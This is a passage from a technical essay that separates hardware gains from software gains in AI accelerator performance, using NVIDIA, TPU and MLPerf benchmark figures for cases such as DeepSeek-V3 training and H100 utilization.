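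Forecasters can also reply that they don't need a share, because they want to know how fast computing would improve if one factor stopped. The speedup would be $T_{01}/T_{00}$ if chips stopped improving and software continued, and $T_{10}/T_{00}$ if software stopped and chips continued. Taken at face value, NVIDIA's GPT-J figures imply a speedup of 4 instead of 8 with frozen software, and perhaps 1.7 to 2.1 with a frozen chip. Each ratio uses only two cells of the table and doesn't depend on the order in which the factors are changed. The two ratios multiply to the total speedup only if the interaction is zero.

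The Shapley value can't replace these answers. If a new chip and new software each double the speed on their own, for a combined speedup of 4, it assigns 50% to hardware and 50% to software. It gives the same split if neither helps alone but the two together make the system 4 times as fast. Yet freezing the chip leaves a speedup of 2 in the first case and none in the second. *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (2019) warns about a similar problem in explanations of machine-learning predictions, where contributions that add up to the total can hide interactions.

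Researchers have already used Shapley values for the related question of how much AI progress came from more computation and how much from better algorithms. In Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), algorithms account for between 25% and 71% of the improvement, depending on which two image models are compared. Ho and colleagues attribute 5% to 40% of the progress in language models to algorithms and the rest to scaling. These figures describe the past well enough, but they are less useful for predicting what would happen if computation stopped growing, because some algorithms help only at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two scale-dependent changes, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and data, make up 88% of the efficiency gains it measured. Most of those gains would have been smaller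 with much less computation.

The forecaster's question is hard to answer even with all four cells filled in, because engineers wrote the table's new software while new chips kept arriving. If chips stopped improving, the engineers who now rewrite kernels for each generation could spend that time on the old chips, whose speed might rise further than $T_{01}$ suggests. If software work stopped, chip designers could no longer count on NVIDIA's engineers to write kernels for difficult new instructions, and they might build chips that are easier to program.

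## Vendors' comparisons of one generation with the next

A vendor that launches a new chip usually tests it with current software and compares the result with an older figure for the previous chip. This leaves the two-by-two table without results for the old chip with new software or the new chip with old software. For some of NVIDIA's best-known comparisons, other tests supply some of the missing results, including several tests that NVIDIA published.

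### The 2017 slide on GoogLeNet

At its 2017 developer conference, NVIDIA showed a slide with the headline "Over 80x DL [deep learning] Training Performance in 3 Years". The chart, in NVIDIA's *AI for Industry* (2017), compares how fast four systems trained GoogLeNet, an image-recognition model. Its dates run only from early 2015 to the second quarter of 2017.

| System | Generation | Library |
|---|---|---|
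| 1 K80 | Kepler | cuDNN 2 |
| 4 M40 | Maxwell | cuDNN 3 |
| 8 P100 | Pascal | cuDNN 6 |
| 8 V100 | Volta | cuDNN 7 |

The number of cards rose eightfold, so the gain per card is only about tenfold. The true figure is probably a bit higher, because GPUs that train a model together lose time exchanging results. On the same slide, NVIDIA gives an efficiency of 85% for a larger group of GPUs. At that efficiency, eight cards do the work of 6.8, and the gain per card is about twelvefold.

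Even the card count is ambiguous, because a K80 card has two GPU chips. If NVIDIA used both, the last system has only four times as many chips as the first, and the gain per chip is a factor of 20. If it used one, the gain per chip is a factor of 10, or 5 when each chip in the last system is compared with a fully used K80 card.

Whichever figure is right, it reflects the combined effect of three changes of architecture and five major versions of cuDNN. The number format may have changed too. The chart doesn't show whether the V100s used FP32 or FP16, and NVIDIA gives the V100's peak as 15 trillion operations per second in FP32 and 120 trillion in FP16 on its Tensor Cores.

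Microway's *Deep Learning Benchmarks of NVIDIA Tesla P100 PCIe, Tesla K80*, an outside test, partly separates the effect of the hardware from that of the software, because it compared three of the four chips using the same library, cuDNN 5.1. In the Torch framework, training GoogLeNet on a batch of 128 images took 914 milliseconds on one K80 chip, 433 on an M40 and 247 on a P100, so the P100 was 3.7 times as fast as one K80 chip. The ratio was 3.9 in TensorFlow and 4.4 in Caffe.

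Microway did not test the V100, but another chart on NVIDIA's slide shows eight V100s training ResNet-50 in 7.4 hours, compared with 18 hours for eight P100s. That is a factor of 2.4, though it also includes the effect of newer software. Multiplying 3.7 by 2.4 gives a gain of about 9 per chip. If NVIDIA's K80 figure used one chip, the total gain is 10, which leaves a factor of only 1.1 for the improvement in cuDNN between versions 2 and 5.1. If it used both chips, the total is 20, which leaves a factor of 2.2. These estimates are rough because they apply a ResNet-50 ratio to GoogLeNet, but they show that the improvement attributed to cuDNN depends heavily on how many of the K80's chips were used, which the chart does not specify.

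The last bar was also an early measurement. NVIDIA notes that the V100s in the neighboring charts were pre-production hardware. It first reported 4,200 images per second on ResNet-50 from a server with eight V100s, and a year later it got 7,850 from the same server. A chart drawn in 2018 could therefore have shown a much larger speedup for the same chip.

NVIDIA still publishes long-run totals of this kind, and people often cite them in support of Huang's law, the idea that GPUs improve much faster than Moore's law would predict. The company now puts the gain in inference throughput per megawatt over six architectures at 1,000,000 times.

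### The 2026 DeepSeek-V3 record

In 2026 NVIDIA announced a record for training DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. Using its Megatron Core training library, NVIDIA reached 1,648 trillion operations per second (TFLOP/s) per GPU on 256 GPUs in GB300 NVL72 systems, which are racks of 72 Blackwell Ultra chips. It compared this with 606 TFLOP/s in "earlier GB200 NVL72 results" and described the difference as about 3 times "in a single generation". The ratio is 2.72. The GB200 rack contains ordinary Blackwell chips, so the change was a revision of one architecture, a much smaller step than the one from Hopper to Blackwell.

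NVIDIA also reported that software alone had made the GB300 system 1.5 times as fast in six months, with larger gains in two other training frameworks, TorchTitan and JAX. According to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Sets New AI Training Records*, throughput with Megatron Core rose from 1,088 TFLOP/s in November 2025 to 1,648 by June 2026. Dividing 2.72 by this gain leaves 1.80, but that can't simply be credited to the chip, because it is the ratio of 1,088 to 606, and those two figures also come from different dates.

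The 606, an early result for this model on the GB200, appears in *Performance*, NVIDIA's page of benchmark results for its NeMo training framework. NVIDIA measured it with release 25.07, from July 2025, four months before the first GB300 figure. By release 25.09 the GB200 had reached 899, although in that test the model could drop tokens when an expert had too many, which saves work.

NVIDIA kept testing the GB200 after the GB300 arrived. The next table combines the July 2025 result with results from the archive of NVIDIA's *Performance* and from its editions for the company's June 2026 and August releases. Speeds are in TFLOP/s per GPU.

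| NeMo release | GB200 | GB300 | GB300 ÷ GB200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25.07 | 606 | not listed | |
| 25.11 | 1,003 | 1,088 | 1.08 |
| 26.02 | 1,028 | 1,199 | 1.17 |
| 26.06.01 | 1,280 | 1,640 | 1.28 |
| 26.08 | 1,276 | 1,635 | 1.28 |

With the June 2026 software on both, the GB300 was 1.28 times as fast as the GB200. Software updates since July 2025 had made the GB200 2.11 times as fast. The two factors multiply to 2.7, so most of the gain NVIDIA presented as generational was also available to people who already owned a GB200. On a logarithmic scale, the chip accounts for 25% of the total gain if the software is changed first. Calculating its share if the chip is changed first would require a GB300 result with the July 2025 software, which NVIDIA doesn't list.

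If the comparison starts from November 2025 instead, results are available for all four combinations of chip and software. The total speedup from a GB200 with the November software to a GB300 with the June software is a factor of 1.64. The chip's share of that speedup is 17% if the chip changes first and 50% if the software changes first. The same months of software work sped up the GB300 by a factor of 1.51 and the GB200 by 1.28, so the interaction is a factor of 1.18.

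The newer chip's advantage grew as the software matured, which is hard to predict from the chips' specifications. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *InferenceX v2*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, note that Blackwell Ultra has the same FP8 throughput and memory bandwidth as Blackwell on paper, and 1.5 times the FP4 throughput. In their inference tests, however, they found gains of up to 1.5 times in FP8 and only 1.1 times in FP4. They suspect that the software for the newer chip was not yet fully optimized. In the training tests, one likely source of the GB300's advantage is its larger memory. In June 2026, NVIDIA split the model into two consecutive stages on the GB300 and four on the GB200, and fewer stages usually mean less waiting.

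Software probably doesn't account for all of the GB200's gain of 2.11. Between July and November 2025 NVIDIA doubled the batch size, the number of text sequences the model processes per weight update, and larger batches tend to use GPUs more efficiently. It also switched from another FP8 recipe to MXFP8, but that made little difference, since the July 2025 result in MXFP8 was 601. In November NVIDIA left out multi-token prediction (MTP), an extra part of the model that predicts further tokens, so each token took about 4% fewer operations. Counting operations instead of tokens largely corrects for this. In the later tests NVIDIA also forced tokens to spread evenly among the experts. Real training is less even, so a buyer should expect lower speeds on either chip.

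*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports 368 TFLOP/s for the H100, 1,048 for the GB200 and 1,233 for the GB300 on the same model, each with the full set of software optimizations. The GB200 was 2.8 times as fast as the H100. With the July 2025 software, the H100 reached 230 TFLOP/s and the GB200 606, a ratio of 2.6. On software of the same date, moving from Hopper to Blackwell thus gave about the same speedup as the "3x" that NVIDIA reported within Blackwell.

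These four figures also give a fairly stable split between hardware and software. The speedup from the H100 in July 2025 to the GB200 in the later tests was 4.6x, and hardware accounts for 64% or 69% of it, depending on which change is counted first. The H100 tests used 1,024 GPUs and the GB200 tests used 256, which probably favored the GB200 a little.

Multiplying published ratios to get a long-run trend can count the same gain twice. The GB200's June 2026 speed is 3.5 times the H100's 368 TFLOP/s. Multiplying this by NVIDIA's 2.72 for the next step gives 9.5, but dividing the next generation's 1,648 TFLOP/s by 368 gives only 4.5. The product counts the GB200's software gain twice because the 3.5 already includes it and the 2.72 is measured from the chip's early result, before that gain.

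### Up to 50 times Hopper's throughput per megawatt

In February 2026 NVIDIA announced that GB300 NVL72 systems delivered up to 50 times Hopper's throughput per megawatt when running models, cutting the cost per token by a factor of up to 35. The figures came from InferenceX, a public benchmark by SemiAnalysis. The Hopper results were recent, and Patel and colleagues describe their H100 baseline as strong, with modern serving techniques. NVIDIA's engineers helped optimize the settings for both generations. The ratio between the two generations depends most on the response speed at which they are compared.

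A system that generates text can process many users' requests in one large batch, which produces the most tokens in total but makes each user wait longer. With smaller batches, each user gets a faster answer and the total falls. Testers therefore measure throughput $T$ at many values of $v$, the number of tokens per second that each user receives, and the ratio between two systems depends on $v$ as well:

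$$R(v) = \frac{T_{\text{new}}(v)}{T_{\text{old}}(v)}$$

An older system usually reaches its limit at a lower response speed than a newer one. Near that limit it can serve very few users, so $T_{\text{old}}$ is small and the ratio is very large, even if the new system doesn't perform especially well at that speed. Beyond the limit, the old system can't provide the service, so the ratio is undefined. An "up to" figure is the highest point the testers measured on this curve.

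Patel and colleagues found that Blackwell produced 9.7 times as many tokens per dollar as Hopper at 40 tokens per second per user, and 65 times as many at 116. At the faster speed, the GB300 had up to 100 times the throughput per GPU of the H100 when the GB300 used FP4 and the H100 used FP8. When both used FP8, it had up to 65 times the throughput.

The relevant speed depends on the service. Among the companies that offered DeepSeek R1 through the marketplace OpenRouter, the one in the middle of the range served it at about 35 tokens per second. At that speed, the gain per dollar would be close to tenfold. NVIDIA replies that coding agents are a growing part of demand and need low latency because they work through many steps in sequence. That is a fair reason to care about the fast end of the curve, but a company running an ordinary chatbot can't expect a fiftyfold gain.

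The ratio varies with response speed even when both systems run the same software. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* tested both in May 2026 with the same serving software on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. At slow response speeds, the GB300 produced about 10,000 tokens per second per GPU and the GB200 about 8,500, a ratio of 1.2. At a somewhat faster speed, the ratio reached 2.83. For training, the ratio between the two systems was 1.28 that June.

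Some of the variation comes from the network. NVIDIA's fast NVLink connection joins 72 GPUs in a GB200 or GB300 rack, but only 8 in a conventional server. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* found that the rack delivered up to 4.4 times the throughput per GPU of servers of the same Blackwell generation, at 125 tokens per second per user. That test used MTP to speed up text generation. In an earlier comparison by Patel and colleagues, the rack's advantage was nearly threefold at 60 tokens per second and had almost vanished at 130. The speed at which the rack helps most therefore also depends on the test setup.

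The advantage also depends on the AI model being run. NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* gives the GB300's maximum advantage over Hopper per watt as 25 times on DeepSeek V4 Pro, 20 on GLM5.1 and 10 on Kimi K2.6. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* puts it at 15 times for DeepSeek V4 Pro on recorded coding-agent sessions.

All these ratios keep changing as software improves. NVIDIA said in February 2026 that improvements to TensorRT-LLM had made the GB200 up to 5 times as fast at low latency in four months. Over a similar period, Patel and colleagues saw no change on a server with H200s, from the Hopper generation. At low latency, Blackwell's lead may therefore have been several times smaller in October 2025 than in February 2026. Patel and colleagues think the H200 stayed flat because its software was already close to the chip's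 limit. It would also have stayed flat if NVIDIA's engineers had been busy with Blackwell, and the speed measurements alone can't show which explanation is right.

The same problem has already come up with Rubin. In July 2026 CoreWeave reported that Rubin delivered 10 times the GB200's throughput per megawatt on DeepSeek R1, at one matched response speed. Two days later Ibarra and colleagues put the advantage at 5.4 times over the GB200 "today" and said it was even wider against the GB200's early software from 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia doubles down on AI factories* (2026) reports that optimizations had raised the GB200's throughput per megawatt more than fourfold in three months. Comparing Rubin with a GB200 result only a few months old could therefore have produced a ratio far larger than 5.4. Rubin's software was also at an early stage, so its throughput per megawatt should rise as well.

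### NVIDIA's case for comparing whole systems

NVIDIA defends such comparisons on the grounds that it designs the chip, network and software together, which it calls "extreme co-design". Its post on the DeepSeek-V3 record explains why this matters for mixture-of-experts models. In every expert layer, each token must be sent to the GPUs that hold its experts, and the results must be sent back. If this takes longer than the computation that runs alongside it, a faster chip alone doesn't help. A weakness in the chip, the links or the communication software can limit the whole system, so NVIDIA measures the complete system's throughput.

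This is a good reason to test complete systems, and it may explain why a new chip's advantage grows with its software, but it is a weaker reason for giving the older system old software. Most of the GB200's gain in training came long after NVIDIA had finished designing the chip, and techniques that suit the new racks can also run on older systems. For example, the H100 baseline in InferenceX also spread a model's experts over many GPUs, but it had to use a slower network between servers.

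On DeepSeek-V3 training, the interaction between chip and software contributed a factor of 1.18 to the speedup between the two Blackwell versions and about 1.08 between Hopper and Blackwell. If chip and software worked only as a pair, the interaction would make up most of the speedup. Both factors may be too low, because even the "old" software in each comparison already supported the newer chip.

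The speedup a buyer gets from a new machine depends on whether the old one's software would otherwise have been updated. A laboratory that had left a K80 untouched since early 2015 and replaced it with eight V100s might have seen a speedup of 80, because it would have changed hardware and software at once. But software updates for a supported chip usually cost little compared with new hardware. A GB200 owner in June 2026 could go from 606 to about 1,280 TFLOP/s by updating the software and settings, and buying a GB300 would then add 28%.

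## The same chip with newer software

The doubling that a GB200 owner gets from an update is a same-chip gain, a speedup from newer software on unchanged hardware. Testers can measure such a gain directly by running one model on one machine before and after an update. The chip's peak throughput $P$ stays the same and cancels out, so the gain is the ratio of the later utilization, $U_1$, to the earlier one, $U_0$:

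$$\text{same-chip gain} = \frac{P \times U_1}{P \times U_0} = \frac{U_1}{U_0} \leq \frac{1}{U_0}$$

The limit on the right exists because utilization can't exceed 100%. Software that starts at 10% utilization can speed up at most tenfold, and software that starts at 50% at most twofold. The ratio and the limit both assume that the number format stays the same.

### A year of updates on the H100

In *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, Patel and Nishball (2025) tracked H100 utilization across versions of NVIDIA's NeMo Megatron-LM software from January to December 2024. The task was to train GPT-3 175B, OpenAI's 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters, on 128 GPUs. The table gives the utilization they reported and the delivered throughput calculated from it, in TFLOP/s per GPU.

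| | January 2024 | December 2024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 utilization | 34% | 54% | 1.59 |
| FP8 utilization | 29.5% | 39.5% | 1.34 |
| BF16 delivered throughput | 336 | 534 | 1.59 |
| FP8 delivered throughput | 584 | 782 | 1.34 |
| FP8 ÷ BF16 throughput | 1.74 | 1.46 | |

Patel and Nishball put the BF16 gain at 57%, presumably from unrounded figures. They credit NVIDIA's cuDNN and cuBLAS engineers, who wrote better fused kernels around Hopper's `wgmma` instruction, and the NCCL engineers, who changed how GPUs exchange data. NCCL's routines run on the same streaming multiprocessors as the model's arithmetic, and the new versions used fewer of them, leaving more for matrix multiplication. Patel and Nishball don't break down the gain by cause, so it isn't clear how much of it older chips would also have seen. The `wgmma` kernels could not have sped up an A100, which lacks the instruction.

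SemiAnalysis published these results, but NVIDIA measured them on Eos, its internal H100 cluster, using scripts from its benchmarking team. Cloud companies can earn a certificate from NVIDIA by matching the numbers, so outsiders have some chance to check them. Using one cluster helps a comparison of software versions, because the same chip can perform differently from one cloud to another. In an earlier SemiAnalysis comparison, Google's older H100 service had 10% lower utilization than average when training models of about 70 billion parameters, and 15% to 20% lower on a mixture-of-experts model.

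Training ran faster in FP8 than in BF16 despite lower utilization, because the H100's peak (without sparsity) is 1,979 TFLOP/s in FP8 and 989 in BF16. FP8 reached 39.5% of its peak, or 782 TFLOP/s, while BF16 reached 54%, or about 534. The costs in the article allow a rough check of the FP8 figure. At $1.42 per GPU-hour, training in FP8 cost 54.2 cents per million tokens in December, which implies 728 tokens per second per GPU. A model of this kind needs about six operations per parameter, or 1.05 trillion in total, for each training token, which gives 764 TFLOP/s. That is close to the 782 in the table, and the estimate leaves out some of the operations in attention.

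FP8 has lower utilization partly because it speeds up only some of the work. Matrix multiplications can take half as long, but exchanging data between GPUs and running the layers that stay at higher precision take about as long as before. FP8's advantage also shrank during the year, so an estimate of how much it adds to an H100 would have been 74% in January but 46% in December. This is surprising because BF16 is the older format, and one might expect its kernels to have had less room for improvement. Perhaps better matrix kernels help less in FP8, where matrix multiplication takes up a smaller part of the total time.

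### Whether the gains level off

The series began between eight months and a year after companies started deploying the H100 in large numbers, depending on which of the article's dates one uses. It therefore misses the chip's earliest software, and the total gain since launch was probably larger.

For the period after the series, Patel and Nishball tested Llama 3 8B, a small language model from Meta. Its training speed on the H100 rose only slightly from November 2024 to April 2025. This is some evidence that the software had matured, but the test covers just five months and a different model. Llama 3 8B fits on far fewer GPUs than GPT-3 and needs much less communication between them, so an improvement in NCCL like the one that helped GPT-3 would have helped it less.

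Results for the larger Llama models suggest a ceiling on utilization more strongly. In BF16, Llama 3 405B reached about 54% utilization on clusters of 576 to 2,304 H100s, and Llama 3 70B reached 53.7% to 54.5%. GPT-3 was at 54% at the end of 2024. Because three large models of different sizes reached nearly the same utilization, the software has probably reached a limit that they share, although another year of work might still raise that limit.

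That limit doesn't apply to other kinds of models, however. NVIDIA's DeepSeek-V3 tests on the H100, described above, show a gain of 1.6 times after July 2025, more than two years after the chip's release, though some settings may have differed as well as the software. Still, DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which spends much more of its time sending tokens between GPUs than GPT-3 does, and engineers had done less work on that problem. A chip's software can be mature for one type of model and immature for another, so a popular new architecture can lead to further gains on old hardware.

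This effect is more obvious with new chips. In August 2025 Patel and Nishball reported that nobody had yet completed a large training run on GB200 racks, because of hardware failures and immature software. They expected the software to improve considerably by the end of the year. The software did improve, and in NVIDIA's tests DeepSeek-V3 training on the GB200 sped up by about two-thirds between July and November, although some of the gain came from a larger batch size.

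### Sixfold and tenfold gains from a low start

Some same-chip gains in 2026 were far larger than those on the H100. NVIDIA reported that its optimizations had made DeepSeek-V3 training on the GB300 about 6 times as fast in TorchTitan, PyTorch's system for training large models. In JAX, a framework from Google, the gain was nearly tenfold in six months. In NVIDIA's own Megatron Core, the gain on the same racks was only 1.5 times.

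JAX reached 1,025 TFLOP/s per GPU with the latest software, so it must have started at a little over 100. The GB300's peak is about 2,500 TFLOP/s in BF16 and 5,000 in FP8, so JAX started at 4% utilization or less. Megatron Core ran the same model at 1,088 TFLOP/s in November 2025 and 1,648 the following June. If JAX's six months covered roughly the same period, JAX went from about a tenth of Megatron Core's speed to 62% of it.

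The tenfold gain can then be split into two factors:

$$\underbrace{10}_{\text{JAX's gain}} \approx \underbrace{1.5}_{\text{Megatron Core's gain}} \times \underbrace{6.6}_{\text{catching up}}$$

The first factor is how much the fastest available software improved. The second is how far JAX closed the gap with that software, which accounts for about four-fifths of JAX's total gain on a logarithmic scale. Most of that gain was therefore already available on a GB300 to anyone willing to use Megatron Core. The same calculation isn't possible for TorchTitan because NVIDIA doesn't give a starting speed, a final speed or a period for it.

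Patel and Nishball say such a gap arises because NVIDIA's engineers tend to add performance features to Megatron first, so many are missing from ordinary PyTorch at any given time. They wanted NVIDIA to move each feature to PyTorch within a month and to assign more of its engineers to PyTorch. The 2026 gains may partly reflect such work.

The factor of 10 matters to a laboratory that has written all its training code in JAX. The factor of 1.5 is a better measure of how fast computing improves, because developers with the largest budgets are unlikely to leave a GB300 at 4% utilization for long. They may also have private software faster than anything NVIDIA publishes, in which case even the factor of 1.5 could include gains they already had.

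### Inference gains within a few months

Software for running models has also improved quickly after a chip's launch. NVIDIA (2026) reported in January that updates to TensorRT-LLM had raised throughput per Blackwell GPU by up to 2.8 times in three months. Its charts compare the October 2025 and January 2026 software on a GB200 rack running DeepSeek-R1. Both used NVFP4, so the number format doesn't explain the difference. The newer software was faster at every response speed shown, but 2.8 times was the largest gain, and a typical user would have gained less. In February NVIDIA reported a figure of up to 5 times in four months at low latency. The increase may reflect further software improvements, a different choice of point on the curve, or both.

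Costs fell even faster for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model that OpenAI released on August 5, 2025. At 100 tokens per second per user, NVIDIA put the cost on its B200 GPU at 11 cents per million tokens on launch day and 2 cents two months later. Several changes contributed. The table gives approximate throughput per GPU at that speed.

| Software and method | Tokens per second per GPU |
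|---|---|
| TensorRT-LLM at the model's launch | 6,000 |
| Tuned version used for the InferenceMAX benchmark | 10,000 |
| New ways of dividing the model among GPUs, with more requests at once | up to 30,000 |
| Speculative decoding | 30,000 |

InferenceMAX is the earlier name of SemiAnalysis' InferenceX. Tuning the existing software raised the figure from 6,000 to 10,000, a factor of about 1.7. The last two rows show separate ways of reaching 30,000, and NVIDIA gives no result for the two together. In either case, later changes in how the system ran the model account for about two-thirds of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

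One of those changes was to divide the model differently. When two GPUs share gpt-oss-120b, each can run the attention layers for its own requests and hold half the experts (64), with tokens sent between them over NVLink. This lets the system process more requests at once. Some of the reported gain comes from that alone, because the benchmark had tested at most 64 simultaneous requests and NVIDIA's later runs used more. The two tests therefore differed in their range of settings as well as their software.

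Speculative decoding changes the procedure itself. A language model normally produces one token per pass, and in each pass the GPU has to read the model's weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. With speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass. The system accepts the proposals up to the first wrong one and adds one token from the large model. If the draft model proposes three tokens and each is right with probability 0.8, a pass produces on average

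$$1 + 0.8 + 0.8^2 + 0.8^3 \approx 2.95$$

tokens instead of one. The real speedup is smaller, since drafting and checking take time. NVIDIA's threefold gain depended on a new draft model trained for gpt-oss, and how often its proposals are right depends on the text, not on the chip. The same method can work on a Hopper GPU too. Comparing a B200 that uses it with an H200 that doesn't would therefore make the newer chip look better than it is.

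Speculative decoding is hard to classify as either a software gain or a gain in algorithmic efficiency, which measures how few operations a method needs. It adds operations, because the large model also checks proposals that turn out to be wrong, but it runs faster because it uses hardware that would otherwise wait for memory. By that definition, it counts as higher utilization. A forecaster who treats it as an algorithmic advance would need to exclude it from the software gain to avoid counting the same speedup twice.

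Lower-precision formats raise a similar problem. In the GPT-3 series, going from BF16 with the January software to FP8 with the December software made the H100 2.3 times as fast. Better BF16 software accounts for a factor of 1.59, and the change of format for a factor of 1.46. A company could call the whole 2.3 a software gain on the same chip, which would be correct in the sense that the hardware didn't change. But the H100 had FP8 units from the start, and switching to them changes the arithmetic, which can affect the model's quality. A clean before-and-after test needs the same format, decoding method and range of batch sizes in both runs.

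### Earlier tests on GPUs and Google's TPUs

In *Benchmarking TPU, GPU, and CPU Platforms for Deep Learning*, Wang, Wei and Brooks (2019) at Harvard tested successive software versions on NVIDIA's V100 and on the second version of Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip designed for neural networks. They used six well-known models and thousands of artificial ones of different types and sizes, produced by a generator called ParaDnn.

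On the TPU, they compared versions 1.7 to 1.12 of Google's TensorFlow framework, which came out over about seven months in 2018 and included XLA, the TPU's compiler. On the V100, they updated TensorFlow and also moved from CUDA 9.0 to CUDA 10. The table gives 90th-percentile speedups for the artificial models, so only one model in ten gained more.

| Type of model | TPU v2 | V100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 7.0 | 5.2 |
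| Convolutional, residual blocks | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Convolutional, bottleneck blocks | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Simple recurrent (processes a sequence step by step) | 9.7 | 1.09 |
| LSTM (a recurrent type) | 6.3 | 1.04 |
| GRU (a recurrent type) | 6.3 | 1.06 |

Wang and colleagues concluded that CUDA updates had brought smaller gains than TensorFlow updates had on the TPU. They thought the likely reason was that CUDA was more mature, since CUDA and GPUs had been in wide use since before 2010 and Google had only announced this TPU in May 2017. That explanation fits the results for recurrent models very well, but not those for convolutional models, where the V100 gained at least as much as the TPU.

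The number format probably explains the exception. The baseline on both chips was TensorFlow 1.7 with 32-bit numbers, while the later results appear to include 16-bit ones. Reportedly, 16-bit numbers alone could more than double the V100's speed on convolutional models, partly by making room for larger batches. Among the well-known models, updating to CUDA 9.2 sped up the ResNet-50 image model by only 8% and the others by less than 1%. On the TPU, switching to 16 bits sped up fully connected models by up to 1.8 times, so most of their sevenfold gain must have come from elsewhere, very likely from the compiler.

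Progress on the TPU was also uneven. TensorFlow 1.8 slowed down fully connected and convolutional models, and version 1.9 restored their speed. Recurrent models gained little until version 1.11, which made the simple kind about ten times as fast. DenseNet and MobileNet, two well-known image models, hardly improved. The measured gain from seven months of compiler work could therefore be almost nothing or about tenfold, depending on the model tested.

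Even at a single point in time, a chip's speed on the same model depended on the code it ran. Wang and colleagues found the TPU board 6.2 times as fast as a V100 on ResNet-50 when both ran Google's version, but only 4.2 times as fast when they used NVIDIA's published V100 speed. The V100 was therefore about 1.5 times as fast with NVIDIA's code as with Google's. The researchers couldn't reproduce NVIDIA's speed because it relied on libraries that NVIDIA had not released.

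NVIDIA's own before-and-after figures from those years also depend on the baseline. AIwire's *Nvidia, Google Tie in Second MLPerf Training ‘At-Scale’ Round* (2019) reports NVIDIA's claim that the same DGX-1 server trained ResNet-50 four times as fast in 2019 as at its launch in 2017. NVIDIA had first reported 4,200 images per second for a server with eight V100s, and four times that is 16,800. But its best standalone code in 2018 processed 1,360 images per second on one V100, or at most about 10,900 on eight. Unless the V100 sped up a great deal again within a year, the fourfold gain must either start from a slower run than the one NVIDIA first advertised or refer to total training time, which also falls if a model needs fewer passes through the data.

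### Why compilers improve after the chip ships

When TPU hardware doubled in speed within six months, Google's Cliff Young took this to mean that "we haven't quite worked out how to best use our machines" (McLellan, 2018, *Google TPU Software*).

On one training benchmark, the cost of using a Cloud TPU fell from under $50 to $35 over six months. Part of that drop came from lower rental prices, so such cost figures do not measure speed alone.

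The TPU depends on its compiler, XLA, even more than a GPU does. Each TPU instruction is a bundle of operations for several units, and XLA decides in advance which operations go together. XLA also controls when data moves between the chip's main memory and its fast local memory, which some other chips leave partly to automatic caches. If XLA schedules something badly, the hardware can do little to correct it while the program runs.

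In 2021 Google's designers published a list of lessons from their first TPUs. According to McLellan's summary, *Ten Lessons from Three Generations of Google TPUs* (2021), one lesson is that much of a compiler's progress comes after the hardware is available. Compiler writers can start earlier on simulators, but they need the real chip to measure how long programs take. A new chip reaches its potential sooner if its compiler can reuse earlier optimizations, so *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (Jouppi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) ranks compiler compatibility above binary compatibility, the ability to run old compiled programs unchanged.

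Google has largely kept to that approach. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, report that every training TPU up to Ironwood, from 2025, has kept the basic layout of the 2017 chip, and that XLA has been the one constant in the software. They argue that this stability makes programs easier to optimize for each new TPU. If they are right, a new TPU should start at higher utilization than a GPU whose kernels need rewriting, and should gain less from later software. They don't publish before-and-after tests that would confirm this. The compiler also still has to handle hardware changes in each generation. Ironwood, for example, added FP8 arithmetic, and it has larger matrix units than earlier TPUs and instructions over 50% wider than those of the 2017 chip.

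### How the starting date changes the result

A before-and-after test isolates the effect of software on one chip. In the two-by-two table, testing the newer chip with old and new software gives $T_{11}/T_{10}$, whose logarithm is $S + I$. This ratio therefore includes improvements that would help any chip and improvements that work only on the newer one. Separating them requires testing the same update on the older chip too, as NVIDIA did with DeepSeek-V3 on the GB200 and GB300.

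The result also depends heavily on when the test starts. NVIDIA's results for DeepSeek-V3 on the GB200 give three different gains, all measured to the same endpoint of 1,280 TFLOP/s in June 2026.

| Software at the start | Starting throughput (TFLOP/s) | Gain by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 606 | 2.11 |
| November 2025 | 1,003 | 1.28 |
| February 2026 | 1,028 | 1.25 |

A gain measured from the first release includes engineers' early fixes to the most obvious problems and, in this case, the change of batch size. Measuring from a few months later excludes most of that. Either starting point is reasonable, but without the starting utilization, readers can tell little about how much further performance could improve.

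Short-run gains are a poor basis for annual growth rates. A gain of 2.8 times every three months would come to 61 times a year. Even the more modest H100 gain can't continue for long. BF16 utilization rose by a factor of 1.59 in 2024, to 54%. A second year at that rate would bring it to 86% and a third to 136%, which is impossible. From 54%, better software can speed up the same BF16 operations by at most a factor of 1.85. Any further speedup on that chip would have to come from lower-precision formats or from methods that need fewer operations.

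## Standard benchmarks repeated over time

The choice of dates matters less when an outside organization sets them in advance. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and research groups, does this for its MLPerf benchmarks, the most widely used family of AI hardware benchmarks. Its *MLPerf Training Working Group* aims to publish new training results about every six months. Chip makers, server makers and cloud companies run the tests on their own machines, and other participants review the results before publication.

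### MLPerf's rules

Each MLPerf Training test fixes a model, a dataset and a quality target, and measures how long a system takes to reach the target. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) explains that the organizers didn't simply measure throughput because some changes that let a system process data faster also make the model learn less from each example. The ResNet-50 image model, for example, needed about 64 passes through its data with a batch of 4,000 images per weight update. With a batch of 16,000, it could need more than 80, which added about 30% to the computation.

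If a model needs $n$ examples to reach the target, and each of $N$ chips processes $r$ examples per second, the training time is

$$t = \frac{n}{N \times r}$$

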